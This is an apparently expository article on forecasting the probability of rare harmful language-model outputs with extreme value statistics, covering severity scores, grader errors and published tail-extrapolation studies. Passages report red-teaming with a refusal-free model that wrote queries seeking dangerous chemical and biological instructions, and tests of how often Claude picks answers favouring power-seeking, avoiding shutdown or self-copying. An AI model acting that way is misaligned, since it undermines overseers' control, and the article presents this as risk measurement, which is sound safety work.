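GPD tails have a good record here. McNeil and Frey (1999), in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, introduced a widely used two-step method. It first estimates current volatility with a GARCH model, which allows calm and turbulent periods to cluster, and then uses extreme value theory to describe the tail of what remains after adjusting for that volatility. *Predicting tail-related risk measures* (2008) tested the method on data for which the GARCH model was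 wrong and found that its forecasts were generally still very good.

However, value-at-risk usually concerns much more common events. Lerch and colleagues give the 97.5% and 99% levels as typical in financial risk management. Losses should exceed the 99% level on one day in 100, which is 10,000 times as often as a one-in-a-million event. In 1,000 trading days, or about four years, a correct forecast at that level would have about ten violations. A test that rejects the forecast if there are 16 or more violations would wrongly reject a correct forecast about 5% of the time, and would detect a true violation rate of 2% about 85% of the time. At the one-in-a-million level, an analyst would wait about 4,000 years on average for one violation.

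Value-at-risk forecasts also adapt as new returns change the estimated volatility, but a forecast made before an AI model's release gets no such feedback until people use the model.

### Telling one in a million from one in a hundred thousand

An evaluator can do the equivalent of a backtest on AI outputs by grading a new sample and counting the scores above the harmful level. Jones and colleagues also judged their forecasts for language models on held-out data. Suppose the tail model estimates the probability of harm at one in a million, and the evaluator wants to know whether the true probability is one in 100,000. If the outputs are independent, the count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which gives these results.

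| Held-out outputs | Harmful outputs needed to reject the forecast | Chance of rejecting it if the true rate is 1 in a million | Chance of rejecting it if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 0.5% | 26% |
| 300,000 | 2 | 4% | 80% |
| 630,000 | 3 | 3% | 95% |

About 630,000 outputs are therefore enough to keep both kinds of error at or below 5%. This is fewer than the three million needed for a good chance of seeing a one-in-a-million harm, because the evaluator only has to notice the roughly six cases that the higher rate would produce. Detecting a smaller difference in rates takes far more data. With the same error rates, telling one in a million from two in a million takes about 16 million outputs.

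These numbers assume perfect grading. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless output in 100,000, a correct forecast would look about ten times too low, so someone would have to review the flagged outputs.

An evaluator with fewer outputs can test the same curve at lower scores. The next table shows how many of 100,000 held-out outputs would exceed each of three score levels in the graded-outputs example, with a tail fraction of 0.02 and a scale of 1.

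| Shape ξ | Above 8 | Above 10 | Above 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 145 | 35 | 2 |
| 0 | 100 | 13 | 0.09 |
| −0.1 | 56 | 2 | 0 |

If the tail is exponential, the count above 8 would vary by chance by about 10 in either direction, so this sample would usually separate the three curves, although the count above 15 would probably be too small to help. The curves would differ less with real fits, because a heavier fitted tail usually comes with a smaller scale. Even if a curve passes the check at 8 and 10, the evaluator still has to assume that it continues unchanged to 15.

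### Simulated coverage

Simulation can test the method on probabilities as small as one in a million, because the analyst chooses the population and can calculate the true tail probability. The analyst draws many artificial samples of the same size as the real one, applies the whole procedure to each, including the choice of threshold, and counts how many of the resulting intervals contain the true value. For 95% intervals, the share should be about 95%. With 500 artificial samples, the standard error of that share is about one percentage point.

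This check can expose problems that goodness-of-fit tests miss, such as the overly narrow intervals Murphy and colleagues found when they treated the threshold as known.

But coverage measured in a simulation applies only to the simulated population. For severity scores, the analyst should simulate several populations that fit the existing data about equally well, such as a Gaussian, an exponential tail and a moderately heavy one, and pay most attention to the worst result. At least one population should contain a rare group of outputs with very high scores, like the one-in-100,000 component described earlier. A sample of 10,000 would usually miss that group, and a GPD fitted to the other scores could pass every test on them while underestimating the probability of harm by a factor of 12. The analyst cannot tell from the data whether such a group exists, and so needs some other reason to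 think that the worst outputs arise in the same way as the moderately bad ones before trusting the extrapolation.

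## Turning harmful outputs into a severity score

A tail model needs a graded score because yes-or-no labels have no tail to extrapolate. The score must rise as outputs get closer to the harm in question and be highest for the harm itself. In the graded-outputs example, a score above 15 meant serious harm by assumption. For real outputs, someone has to build the score, and different scores for the same outputs can make the tail look heavy, exponential or bounded.

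### Candidate scores

| Score | Range | Meaning of a high value | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier probability | 0 to 1 | The output almost certainly belongs to a bad category | Scores crowd together near 1 |
| Logit of that probability | Unlimited | The same | Certainty may not track severity |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0 upward | The text is improbable according to a language model | Strange text can be harmless |
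| Transformed query risk | Unlimited | The prompt almost always produces the harmful answer | Measuring it can take many samples |
| Grade from a person or model | Usually a few whole numbers | The grader considers the output severe | Ties, and a highest grade |

A classifier probability is the easiest of these to obtain. Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, takes a text and returns a number s between 0 and 1. The logit, log(s/(1 − s)), maps this range onto the whole number line, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9.

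Jones and colleagues score prompts instead of outputs. They convert a query risk p to

ψ = −log(−log p),

which is 4.6 for a risk of 0.99, 0.37 for 0.5 and −2.63 for one in a million. This was also the scale on which they fitted the single Gaussian that so often underestimated the worst risk. Near certainty the transformation behaves like the logit, but it squeezes small risks together. At one in a million, raising the score by only 0.2 multiplies the risk by 12.

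They measured the query risk for dangerous chemical and biological instructions in three ways. The first is to calculate the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model but misses the same instructions in other words. The second is to calculate the probability of a key word given the start of that sentence. This takes just as little compute and usually gives a higher probability, but it measures the risk from an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer. The third is to sample many answers and count those that contain the key word. This comes closest to the real risk but takes far more compute, since 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts is a million answers. With 100 answers per prompt, the smallest nonzero risk that can be measured is 1%, and a count of zero has no finite transformed score.

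A language model can grade behaviour that no key word captures. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) describes a tool in which a model grades conversations from 1 to 10 for how strongly they show a chosen behaviour, such as self-preservation. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of 11 judge models, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human grades on 40 conversations. The model and people agreed most often at the bottom and top of the scale, which is encouraging for a tail model. But the top group covered grades 7 to 10, and 40 conversations cannot show whether a judge can tell a bad output from one so severe that it occurs once in a million outputs.

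Gupta and colleagues also had judges grade the same conversations five times. Claude models hardly ever changed their grades. GPT-5's grades varied considerably, and they varied more for conversations with higher average grades. Random error that grows with the score can make a tail look heavier than it is.

### Ties and upper limits

The GPD is a continuous distribution, so two exceedances should never be exactly equal. Whole-number grades break this assumption because, on a scale from 1 to 10 with a threshold of 7, every exceedance is 8, 9 or 10.

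In *Discrete Extremes*, Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017) used a simulation to show how much ties can distort tail estimates. They drew 8,000 values from a heavy-tailed distribution with a shape parameter of 0.5, rounded them down to whole numbers, and fitted several tail models to the roughly 700 values of 2 or more. The target was an event with a true probability of 1 in 10,000. The table gives averages over 500 repetitions.

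| Data | Tail model | Estimated shape | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | GPD | 0.49 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Rounded | GPD | 8.27 | 1 in 126 |
| Rounded | GPD, with a half-unit correction | 0.37 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Rounded | Discrete GPD | 0.49 | 1 in 10,000 |

With the ordinary GPD, rounding made the estimate 79 times too high. About half of the exceedances equalled the threshold of 2, where the GPD density is 1/σ. The software could therefore keep raising the likelihood by shrinking σ toward zero and using an enormous shape parameter to fit the larger values. This fit had a higher likelihood than the one with the half-unit correction, so choosing between them by likelihood would have selected it. With the correction, the estimate was too low, and the 90% intervals contained the true probability only 20% of the time.

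The discrete GPD solves the problem by giving each whole number k the probability that a GPD assigns to the interval from k to k + 1. Ties matter less when exceedances spread over many values. For example, the discrete GPD and the corrected GPD both gave a shape parameter of 0.88 for the frequencies of common English words.

However, Hitz and colleagues studied only tails without an upper limit, and a ten-point scale has one. Their records of multiple births pooled quintuplets and larger births, so they fitted the tail with that group entered as "five or more". An analyst could partly solve the problem by likewise treating a grade of 10 as "10 or worse". The fit could then estimate how often outputs reach the top grade, but it could not distinguish a serious harm from a catastrophe if both received a 10.

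An upper limit on the score also distorts the estimated shape parameter. Zhou considers a score with a fixed share of outputs exactly at its maximum. As the threshold approaches the maximum, those outputs make up nearly all the exceedances, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of the shape approaches −1, the value for a uniform distribution. Classifier probabilities rarely reach exactly 1, but many can cluster just below it, which has much the same effect. In Zhou's data, a violent threat in fiction, a football supporter's complaint and a quoted quarrel between passengers all scored between 0.995 and 0.998.

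### The choice of scale

Taking logits removes the ceiling, but it is one of many possible transformations. Any increasing transformation keeps the outputs in the same order, so it doesn't change the true probability of passing the harmful level. It can still change the estimate, because a GPD on one scale is generally not a GPD on another.

Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, found that the choice of scale changed forecasts of extreme waves in the North Sea. Engineers may care about wave height or about the drag force on a platform, which is proportional to the height squared. Analysing the heights gave a shape parameter of −0.12, which implies an upper limit, and a 100-year wave height of 14.7 metres. Analysing the squared heights gave a shape parameter of 0.11, which implies no limit, and a 100-year wave height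 of 16.3 metres after converting back. The 95% intervals for the two shape parameters did not overlap, and the forecasts differ more for rarer waves.

A good choice of scale can make tail estimates much more accurate. Wadsworth and colleagues show that squaring Gaussian values brings their tail closer to its limiting form. In the earlier calculation for Gaussian scores, an exponential tail with the correct average excess above the 95th percentile overestimated the probability of exceeding five standard deviations by a factor of about 57. If the analyst squares the exceedances and the threshold first, the same method gives about 1 in 11 million, roughly a third of the true probability of 1 in 3.5 million.

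The best transformation for real scores is unknown. Wadsworth and colleagues therefore estimate the power along with the other parameters, so that the forecast reflects uncertainty about the scale. Their method needs positive data. Toxicity scores lack the natural unit and known relation to force that wave height has, so the analyst has less reason to prefer any particular scale.

### Zhou's test on toxicity scores

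Zhou tested whether the shape parameter reveals differences between language models that simpler statistics miss. The experiment used four open-weight models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Each model completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments that can lead models to produce toxic language. Detoxify then scored the completions for toxicity.

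Before the full runs, Zhou fixed five checks for any pair of models:

1. **Average score.** The 95% interval for the difference in means must lie within 0.10 of zero on the logit scale.
2. **Worst tenth.** The 95% interval for the difference in the average of the worst 10% of scores must lie within 0.20 of zero.
3. **Sample size.** Each model needs at least 500 exceedances.
4. **Fit.** Each model's exceedances must pass the Anderson–Darling test with a p-value above 0.05.
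5. **Stability.** Each estimated shape must change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentile points up or down.

If a pair passes all five checks, its two shapes count as different only if their 95% intervals do not overlap and their estimates differ by more than 0.10.

The minimum of 500 is low for a difference that small. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δξ in an ordinary two-sample test at the 5% level, the number of exceedances from each model must be at least

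2 (1.96 + 0.84)² (1 + ξ)²/(Δξ)².

With shapes near zero and a difference of 0.10, each model needs about 1,570 exceedances. If the threshold is the 95th percentile, that takes about 31,400 prompts per model, which is why Zhou used 30,000. A difference of 0.05 would take about 125,600. Zhou's rule is stricter than the ordinary test. In simulations with 1,500 exceedances, it detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials. It detected a true difference of exactly 0.10 less than half the time, however large the sample.

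The checks identified three results that could have been mistaken for real effects. One came from the 2,000-prompt pilot described earlier, in which input noise appeared to raise Qwen's shape parameter by 0.28, compared with 0.009 in the full runs. The pilot difference was barely larger than its standard error of about 0.26, so chance variation could explain it.

Another false positive came from the choice of scale. All four models seemed to have very heavy tails on the probability scale, with shape estimates between 0.9 and 1.2, but the estimates were close to zero on the logit scale with a higher threshold.

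| Model | Shape, probability scale, 95th percentile | p-value for fit | Shape, logit scale, 99th percentile | p-value for fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.080 | −0.004 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.020 | −0.055 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.004 | −0.099 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | 0.002 | −0.179 | 0.25 |

Zhou attributes the heavy tails to the upper limit of the probability scale. That limit explains the shape of −1.01 estimated for Mistral-Nemo at the 99th percentile of the probability scale, where 14% of the exceedances were above 0.9, but it does not obviously explain large positive shapes. A more likely cause of those is that most of the scores were tiny, averaging 0.0027 for Qwen in the pilot. For small s, the logit is nearly log s, and if log s has an exponential tail with scale σ, then s has a power-law tail with shape σ. An exponential tail with a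 scale near 1 on the logit scale would therefore look very heavy on the probability scale. Extrapolating that heavy tail would give positive probability to scores above 1, which cannot occur.

On the logit scale, the intervals for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo still excluded zero, which suggests bounded tails. The 99th percentile was the only threshold at which all four models passed the checks for fit and stability. Even there, the stability check can only compare results with those at lower thresholds, since no threshold lies two percentile points higher.

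The third false positive appeared at only one threshold. At the 97th percentile of the logit scale, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed in estimated shape by 0.139, their intervals did not overlap, and the pair passed the first four checks. No pair passed those checks at the 95th, 96th, 98th or 99th percentile. Across a wider range of thresholds, Qwen's estimated shape had a standard deviation of 0.168, more than the supposed difference between the models, and the result failed the stability check.

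No pair of models showed a difference, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had ordinary statistics similar enough to compare. At the 99th percentile their shapes differed by 0.095, just below the required 0.10. Zhou interprets this as a failure to detect a difference in the one suitable pair.

Zhou then rescored the same completions by their average negative log-likelihood per token, using Qwen2.5-3B as the judge. This score has no upper limit, but the GPD still failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at all three thresholds. The highest-scoring completions included code in the middle of prose, leftover template text and unnatural instructions. They differed from ordinary completions and from one another, so a single tail curve fitted them badly. They were not especially harmful either, so even a good fit would have estimated the probability of strange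 text, not harmful text.

The study covers one dataset, four models and two scorers. Zhou does not conclude that the GPD is unsuitable for language models, or that the logit is the best transformation. The checks have never confirmed a real difference on language-model data, and Zhou warns that the same sequence of changing the scale and then the threshold could produce a false success elsewhere. Zhou also compared shapes without testing whether a fitted tail predicts how often higher scores occur, which leaves a gap for rare harms.

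### Errors by the grader

A small rate of false alarms can hide a rare harm. Suppose one output in a million is harmful, and a judge catches every harmful output but also flags one harmless output in a thousand. Among a million outputs, the judge flags about 1,001, of which one is harmful, so the measured rate is about a thousand times too high. If the harm vanished, the expected count would fall from 1,001 to 1,000, but chance alone typically moves the observed count by about 32 in either direction.

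Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of content. If θ is the true rate, r the share of violations that the judge catches and f the share of harmless items that it flags, then

measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ).

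When θ and f are both 0.1%, about half of the detections are false. Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction,

θ = (measured rate − f)/(r − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind for language-model judges, together with a confidence interval. The correction works well for common behaviours, but for a one-in-a-million harm it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If f is about one in a thousand, estimating it with a standard error of one in a million takes about a billion outputs known to be harmless.

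Missed harms usually distort the estimate less than false alarms do. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that handle customer transactions, the judge recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If an evaluator knows that a judge catches 20% of harmful outputs, then after n outputs without a flag, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15/n instead of 3/n, a factor of 5 compared with 1,000 for the false alarms. But if the evaluator doesn't know what share of harms the judge misses, the absence of flags gives no bound. A judge's catch rate on common failures may also not hold for the rarest ones.

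Grading errors can also distort the fitted tail without pushing any score above the harmful level. In the graded-outputs example, an error rate of one in a thousand would affect ten outputs. If these were harmless outputs that the grader wrongly scored at 12, the average excess over the threshold would rise from 1 to about 1.29. An exponential tail would then put the probability of a score above 15 at 1 in 114,000 instead of 1 in 1.1 million. If the shape parameter were also estimated, it would probably become positive and raise the probability further.

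The evaluator can correct much of this by having people read the outputs above the threshold. With a fixed threshold and a free tail fraction, only these 200 or so outputs affect the shape and scale, so nobody has to check all 10,000. Pinterest does something similar when its measured rate jumps, relabeling the sample and sending the most influential detections to experts. Dobi and colleagues report that false alarms there are usually borderline material and rarely innocent. But this review misses harmful outputs that scored below the threshold, and a random check of the other 9,800 would probably miss them too if they are rare.

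### Aligning machine scores with human ratings

People cannot rate every output, so the evaluator cannot simply fit the tail to their ratings. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a limited set of human ratings to choose a safe cutoff for a machine score. The language model generates several answers to each prompt in a set, and people rate them all. For any cutoff, the method keeps the answers whose machine score is below it and records the worst human rating among them for each prompt. It then averages these ratings over the worst share of prompts, such as the worst tenth, and picks the highest cutoff at which an upper confidence limit on that average stays within a chosen target.

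In large samples, the guarantee holds even if the machine score ranks answers badly, but the cutoff is then lower, so the model has to generate more answers before one passes. In tests with 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the method kept the tail average within the target on new prompts, and it needed fewer attempts when the two sets of scores agreed more closely.

In those tests, though, the original Detoxify supplied the "human" ratings instead of people, and versions of Detoxify retrained on biased data supplied the machine scores. The experiment shows that the method can correct for disagreement between two related classifiers, but not how far either is from human judgement. The guarantee also covers only prompts from the same distribution as the rated ones.

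The method uses only the observed ratings and does not extrapolate, which limits how far into the tail it can reach. The most extreme average in the tests covered the worst 10% of prompts. Averaging over the worst one in a million would take millions of rated prompts. For a tail model, the method would mainly be useful for checking that machine and human scores agree on moderately bad outputs. If they disagree, that would be a good reason not to extrapolate, though agreement would not guarantee that the scores also match for harmful outputs.

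### Whether a high score means the harm

An output with a very high toxicity score is usually not a catastrophic one. According to a reply in Detoxify's question thread on GitHub, its scores are probabilities, like those of Perspective API, a service for scoring online comments. A Perspective score of 0.8 means that about eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". A rise from 0.9 to 0.999 therefore means greater certainty that a text is toxic, not necessarily greater danger. Polite, accurate instructions for making a biological weapon could score close to zero.

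Converting the scores to logits does not change this, because it keeps them in the same order. A logit of 15 corresponds to a probability of 0.9999997 that a text is toxic. A tail model can estimate the probability of such a score, but no point on the scale marks where harm becomes catastrophic. Context also matters. Chen and colleagues note that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 might be unacceptable at work but fine in historical research.

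The probability of harm has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm and score above x) + P(harm and score at or below x).

A tail model of the score estimates P(score above x), which is at best an upper bound on the probability that an output is catastrophic and scores above x. If nine in ten catastrophic outputs are politely worded and score below x, even a perfect estimate of the toxicity tail leaves out 90% of the risk. The tail model can still be used to estimate something narrower, such as how often an AI model produces text that almost every reader would call toxic.

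Query risk avoids part of this problem because a risk near 1 means, by definition, that the prompt nearly always produces the specified answer. However, the specified answer can still differ from the real harm. An answer can contain the key word without giving usable instructions, or give the instructions without using the word. In their forecasts for real user prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum used the probability that a response begins with an offensive word, which is easy to calculate but further from any serious harm.

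Before fitting a tail to a score, an evaluator can test the score by comparing examples of the harm with ordinary outputs. Red-teamers, who deliberately provoke failures, can often produce these examples. If the examples score about the same as ordinary outputs, the tail provides little information about the harm, however well a GPD fits it. If they score far above everything else with nothing in between, the score may be detecting the harm correctly, but moderately high scores give little evidence of how often it occurs. Extrapolation is most plausible when scores rise gradually from ordinary outputs through near misses to the harm, and when people who read the near misses agree that they are milder versions of the same failure.

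## Tests of tail extrapolation on language models

No published study appears to have fitted the complete splice to AI outputs, but similar models are used in other fields. *How much can a human being lift?* (2026), a study of Olympic weightlifting, combines a GPD tail with a mixture of normal distributions and estimates the threshold together with the other parameters.

The evidence on language models comes from tests of individual parts of the spliced model. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, extended a Gaussian far beyond the data. Jones and colleagues extended an exponential tail from the highest scores and compared it with a Gaussian fitted to all the scores. Zhou fitted a GPD with a free shape parameter but did not use it to predict rarer scores. Eshra and colleagues cite nine recent rare-event studies of language models and describe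 only Jones and colleagues' study as forecasting by extrapolation.

*Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) applies a tail fitted above a threshold to a simpler problem, the errors of networks that approximate a mathematical function. It reports that a small test set gave reliable probabilities for a wide range of large errors.

### A Gaussian extended to rare tokens

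A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a number called a logit to every token in its vocabulary, and the models in Wu and Hilton's experiments always output the token with the largest logit. For a chosen target token and a random input, Wu and Hilton recorded the gap

Δ = logit of the target − largest logit.

The gap is zero when the model outputs the target and negative otherwise, so it works as a severity score with a known critical level, which toxicity scores lack. The simplest method tested, Gaussian logit difference, treats the gaps as Gaussian and calculates the probability of a gap of zero or more. For example, if the gaps averaged −12 with a standard deviation of 2.5, zero would be 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate would be 1 in 1.3 million.

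The experiment used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or hexadecimal characters. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model. They then selected up to 256 target tokens per combination, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 inputs, which would contain the commonest of these tokens 0.7 times on average and the rarest 0.00007 times. (The true values are themselves rough at the rare end, where 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four cases.)

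Wu and Hilton compared the Gaussian with three other methods. Quadratic logit decomposition splits the model's internal activations just before the logits into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and pairs the first part from each input with the second part from every input, which turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The other two methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to produce the target and then corrects for this bias. As a baseline, Wu and Hilton used the best single estimate for all the tokens, since direct counts would nearly always be zero.

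For a true probability p and an estimate q, their main error measure, the Itakura–Saito loss, is

loss = p/q − log(p/q) − 1.

It is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. They also reported the squared error of the logarithm, which the table converts into a typical factor by which the estimates were too high or too low.

| Method | Loss, one layer | Loss, four layers | Typical factor, one layer | Typical factor, four layers |
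|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.62 | 13 | 14 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.48 | 11 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.16 | 7 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.92 | 4 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.48 | 6 | 5 |

The Gaussian barely beat the constant, and in two of the 24 combinations of model and input type it did worse. This was despite help that a real forecast would not have. Instead of using the raw Gaussian probability, Wu and Hilton used the formula

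exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gaps, and chose a, b, c and ε to match the true probabilities of the other tokens. They adjusted the other methods' estimates in a similar way. The losses therefore measure how well each method separates rarer tokens from commoner ones, and not whether its raw probabilities are calibrated. For a harm that has never occurred, an evaluator would have no true probabilities to adjust to.

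Nearly all of the Gaussian's error must come from gaps that do not follow a Gaussian, because there was enough data to fit one precisely. In the example with a gap of 4.8 standard deviations, random error in the mean and standard deviation fitted to 65,000 inputs would change the estimate by only about 7%. Wu and Hilton did not fit a GPD to the tail of the same gaps, so their results do not show whether it would have done better. Repeating the experiment with a GPD above a high threshold would directly test the splice at a probability of one in a million.

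Such a test would still cover only small models, single-token outputs and inputs made of independently drawn tokens. A later study in the same line of work, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), replaces sampling with calculations from the network's structure. This method outperforms random sampling, but the result is for simple, untrained networks.

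### A line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues forecast from query risks, on the scale ψ = −log(−log p) described earlier. They assume that above some high score the logarithm of the share of queries with a higher score falls along a straight line. Their procedure, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, has five steps:

1. Measure the query risk p of each of m evaluation queries and convert it to ψ.
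2. Take the ten highest scores. Give the i-th highest an estimated exceedance probability S of i/(m + 1). (Jones and colleagues do not state this formula, but Schwarzer and Niekum found that it matches their published plot.)
3. Fit a line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten points by least squares.
4. For n deployment queries, find the score where the line reaches S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert that score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

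Fitting a straight line to log S assumes an exponential tail, which is a GPD with shape ξ = 0 and scale σ = −1/a. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the tenth-highest score acts as the threshold and the tail fraction is about 1%. The procedure differs from fitting the GPD part of a spliced model mainly in that it uses least squares instead of maximum likelihood and has no shape parameter to let log S curve.

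Jones and colleagues give two reasons to expect a straight line. Extreme value theory allows three types of limit for the highest values, and the Gumbel type corresponds to a shape of zero. They support this type by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a language model's loss falls roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power. Searching more queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation, so they suggest that log(−log p) for the riskiest query might fall in the same way. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but it does not exclude the other two types. Jones and colleagues suggest testing the fit of each type in future work.

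### A worked forecast

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries and the ten highest scores are −1.50, −1.68, −1.72, −1.82, −1.83, −1.89, −1.90, −1.92, −1.97 and −1.98. The riskiest query produces the harmful answer 1.1% of the time, and the tenth-riskiest 0.07% of the time. The fitted line is

log S = −4.87ψ − 14.27,

which corresponds to a scale of 0.205. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, log(1/n) is −11.51, and the line reaches that value at ψ = −0.57. Converting back gives p = 0.17. The evaluator would therefore expect the riskiest of 100,000 queries to produce the harmful answer about 17% of the time, although no query in the test exceeded 1.1%.

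The same line also forecasts the fraction of queries that are very risky, which Jones and colleagues call the behaviour frequency. A query risk of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.37, and the line forecasts that about one query in 9 million will score at least that high.

Both forecasts depend heavily on the highest score, but the forecast of behaviour frequency is much more sensitive to it. If the riskiest query had a risk of 3% instead of 1.1%, and the other nine stayed the same, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would rise from 17% to 40%. The forecast share of queries with a risk above 0.5 would rise from one in 9 million to one in 250,000, a factor of almost 40.

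A third forecast, the aggregate risk, is the probability of at least one harmful output when the model answers each of n queries once. Jones and colleagues simulate it by drawing n query risks, each from the fitted tail with probability 1/m and otherwise from the observed risks. This is a splice, but it uses the observed scores instead of a Gaussian for the body and an exponential instead of a general GPD for the tail. It may be the closest anyone has come to testing a complete splice on a language model.

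### Forecast errors on Claude models

The misuse experiments covered instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries designed to elicit the instructions. Jones and colleagues then measured query risks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, mostly from the probability of a fixed harmful sentence or a key word in it. They made forecasts from small random sets of these queries and checked the forecasts against much larger sets.

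Another set of experiments tested for misaligned actions by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model). Here the "query risk" is the probability that the model chooses the misaligned answer under a given system prompt.

The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The brackets give the equivalent factor.

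| Forecast | Evaluation size | Deployment size | Error, line through top ten | Error, Gaussian fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.67 (47) | 2.37 (235) |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 100 to 1,000 | up to 100,000 | 0.80 (6) | 3.66 (4,500) |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.29 (19) | 2.52 (330) |
| Misaligned actions, worst query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 0.06 (1.1) | 0.12 (1.3) |
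| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 100 to 1,000 | up to 100,000 | 1.05 (11) | 4.10 (12,500) |

These results are the best available evidence for giving the tail its own parameters. Both methods used the same scores, and the line was more accurate than the Gaussian in every row of the table. The difference was largest for behaviour frequency, where the Gaussian estimates were typically wrong by a factor of thousands.

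As the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the line's average error for the worst misuse query fell from 2.02 to 1.34, while the Gaussian's fell only from 2.41 to 2.33. With 1,000 queries, the line is fitted to the highest 1% of scores instead of the highest 10%, so its data come from farther into the tail. Adding more ordinary scores doesn't correct the Gaussian's wrong shape, as in Wu and Hilton's experiment.

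Averaging forecasts over many evaluation sets reduces random error but not systematic error. For the frequency of misuse, averaging cut the line's error from 0.80 to 0.38, but the Gaussian's only from 3.66 to 3.45. About half of the line's error therefore came from which queries happened to be in the evaluation set. A developer with only one evaluation set could not average out that part.

The Gaussian was sometimes about as accurate as the line. When Jones and colleagues combined each system prompt's answers to ten questions into a single score, the line's average absolute error for the worst prompt was 0.07 and the Gaussian's was 0.06.

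A smaller experiment measured risk more realistically, as the share of sampled answers that contain the key word, using at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries. The line's average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no riskier than the worst in the evaluation. When the worst risk was below 0.5 in the evaluation and above 0.5 in deployment, the line predicted the crossing 75% of the time. Jones and colleagues could not fit the Gaussian because too many queries had a count of zero, whereas fitting the line requires only ten queries with measurable risk.

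Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide how a red-teamer with a fixed budget should search for the riskiest possible query. The red-teamer could generate many queries with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or between a tenth and a hundredth as many with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing whichever model was better in more settings. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

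### Later tests on open-weight models

Schwarzer and Niekum repeated the forecast on eleven open-weight models, with less success. They used 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The query risk was the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They made each forecast from 44 random prompts, repeated it 200 times with new random prompts, and took the median error at each deployment size.

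For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. The table shows the ratio of the actual worst risk to the forecast at the deployment size where each model's risk was most underestimated.

| Qwen3 model | Factor too low | Gemma 3 model | Factor too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 | 270M | 55 |
| 1.7B | 46 | 1B | 5 |
| 4B | 26 | 4B | 34 |
| 8B | 26 | 12B | 160 |
| 14B | 28 | 27B | 246 |
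| 32B | 19 | | |

Neither family shows a steady trend with size, so these results give no reason to expect larger models to have more predictable tails. They are also a harsher measure than the averages for the Claude models because they show each model's worst case. With only 44 prompts, the ten highest scores are the top 23%, which is hardly a tail. The prompts were also more varied than those in Jones and colleagues' misuse sets, because real users wrote them about many subjects, while each misuse set concerned a single question.

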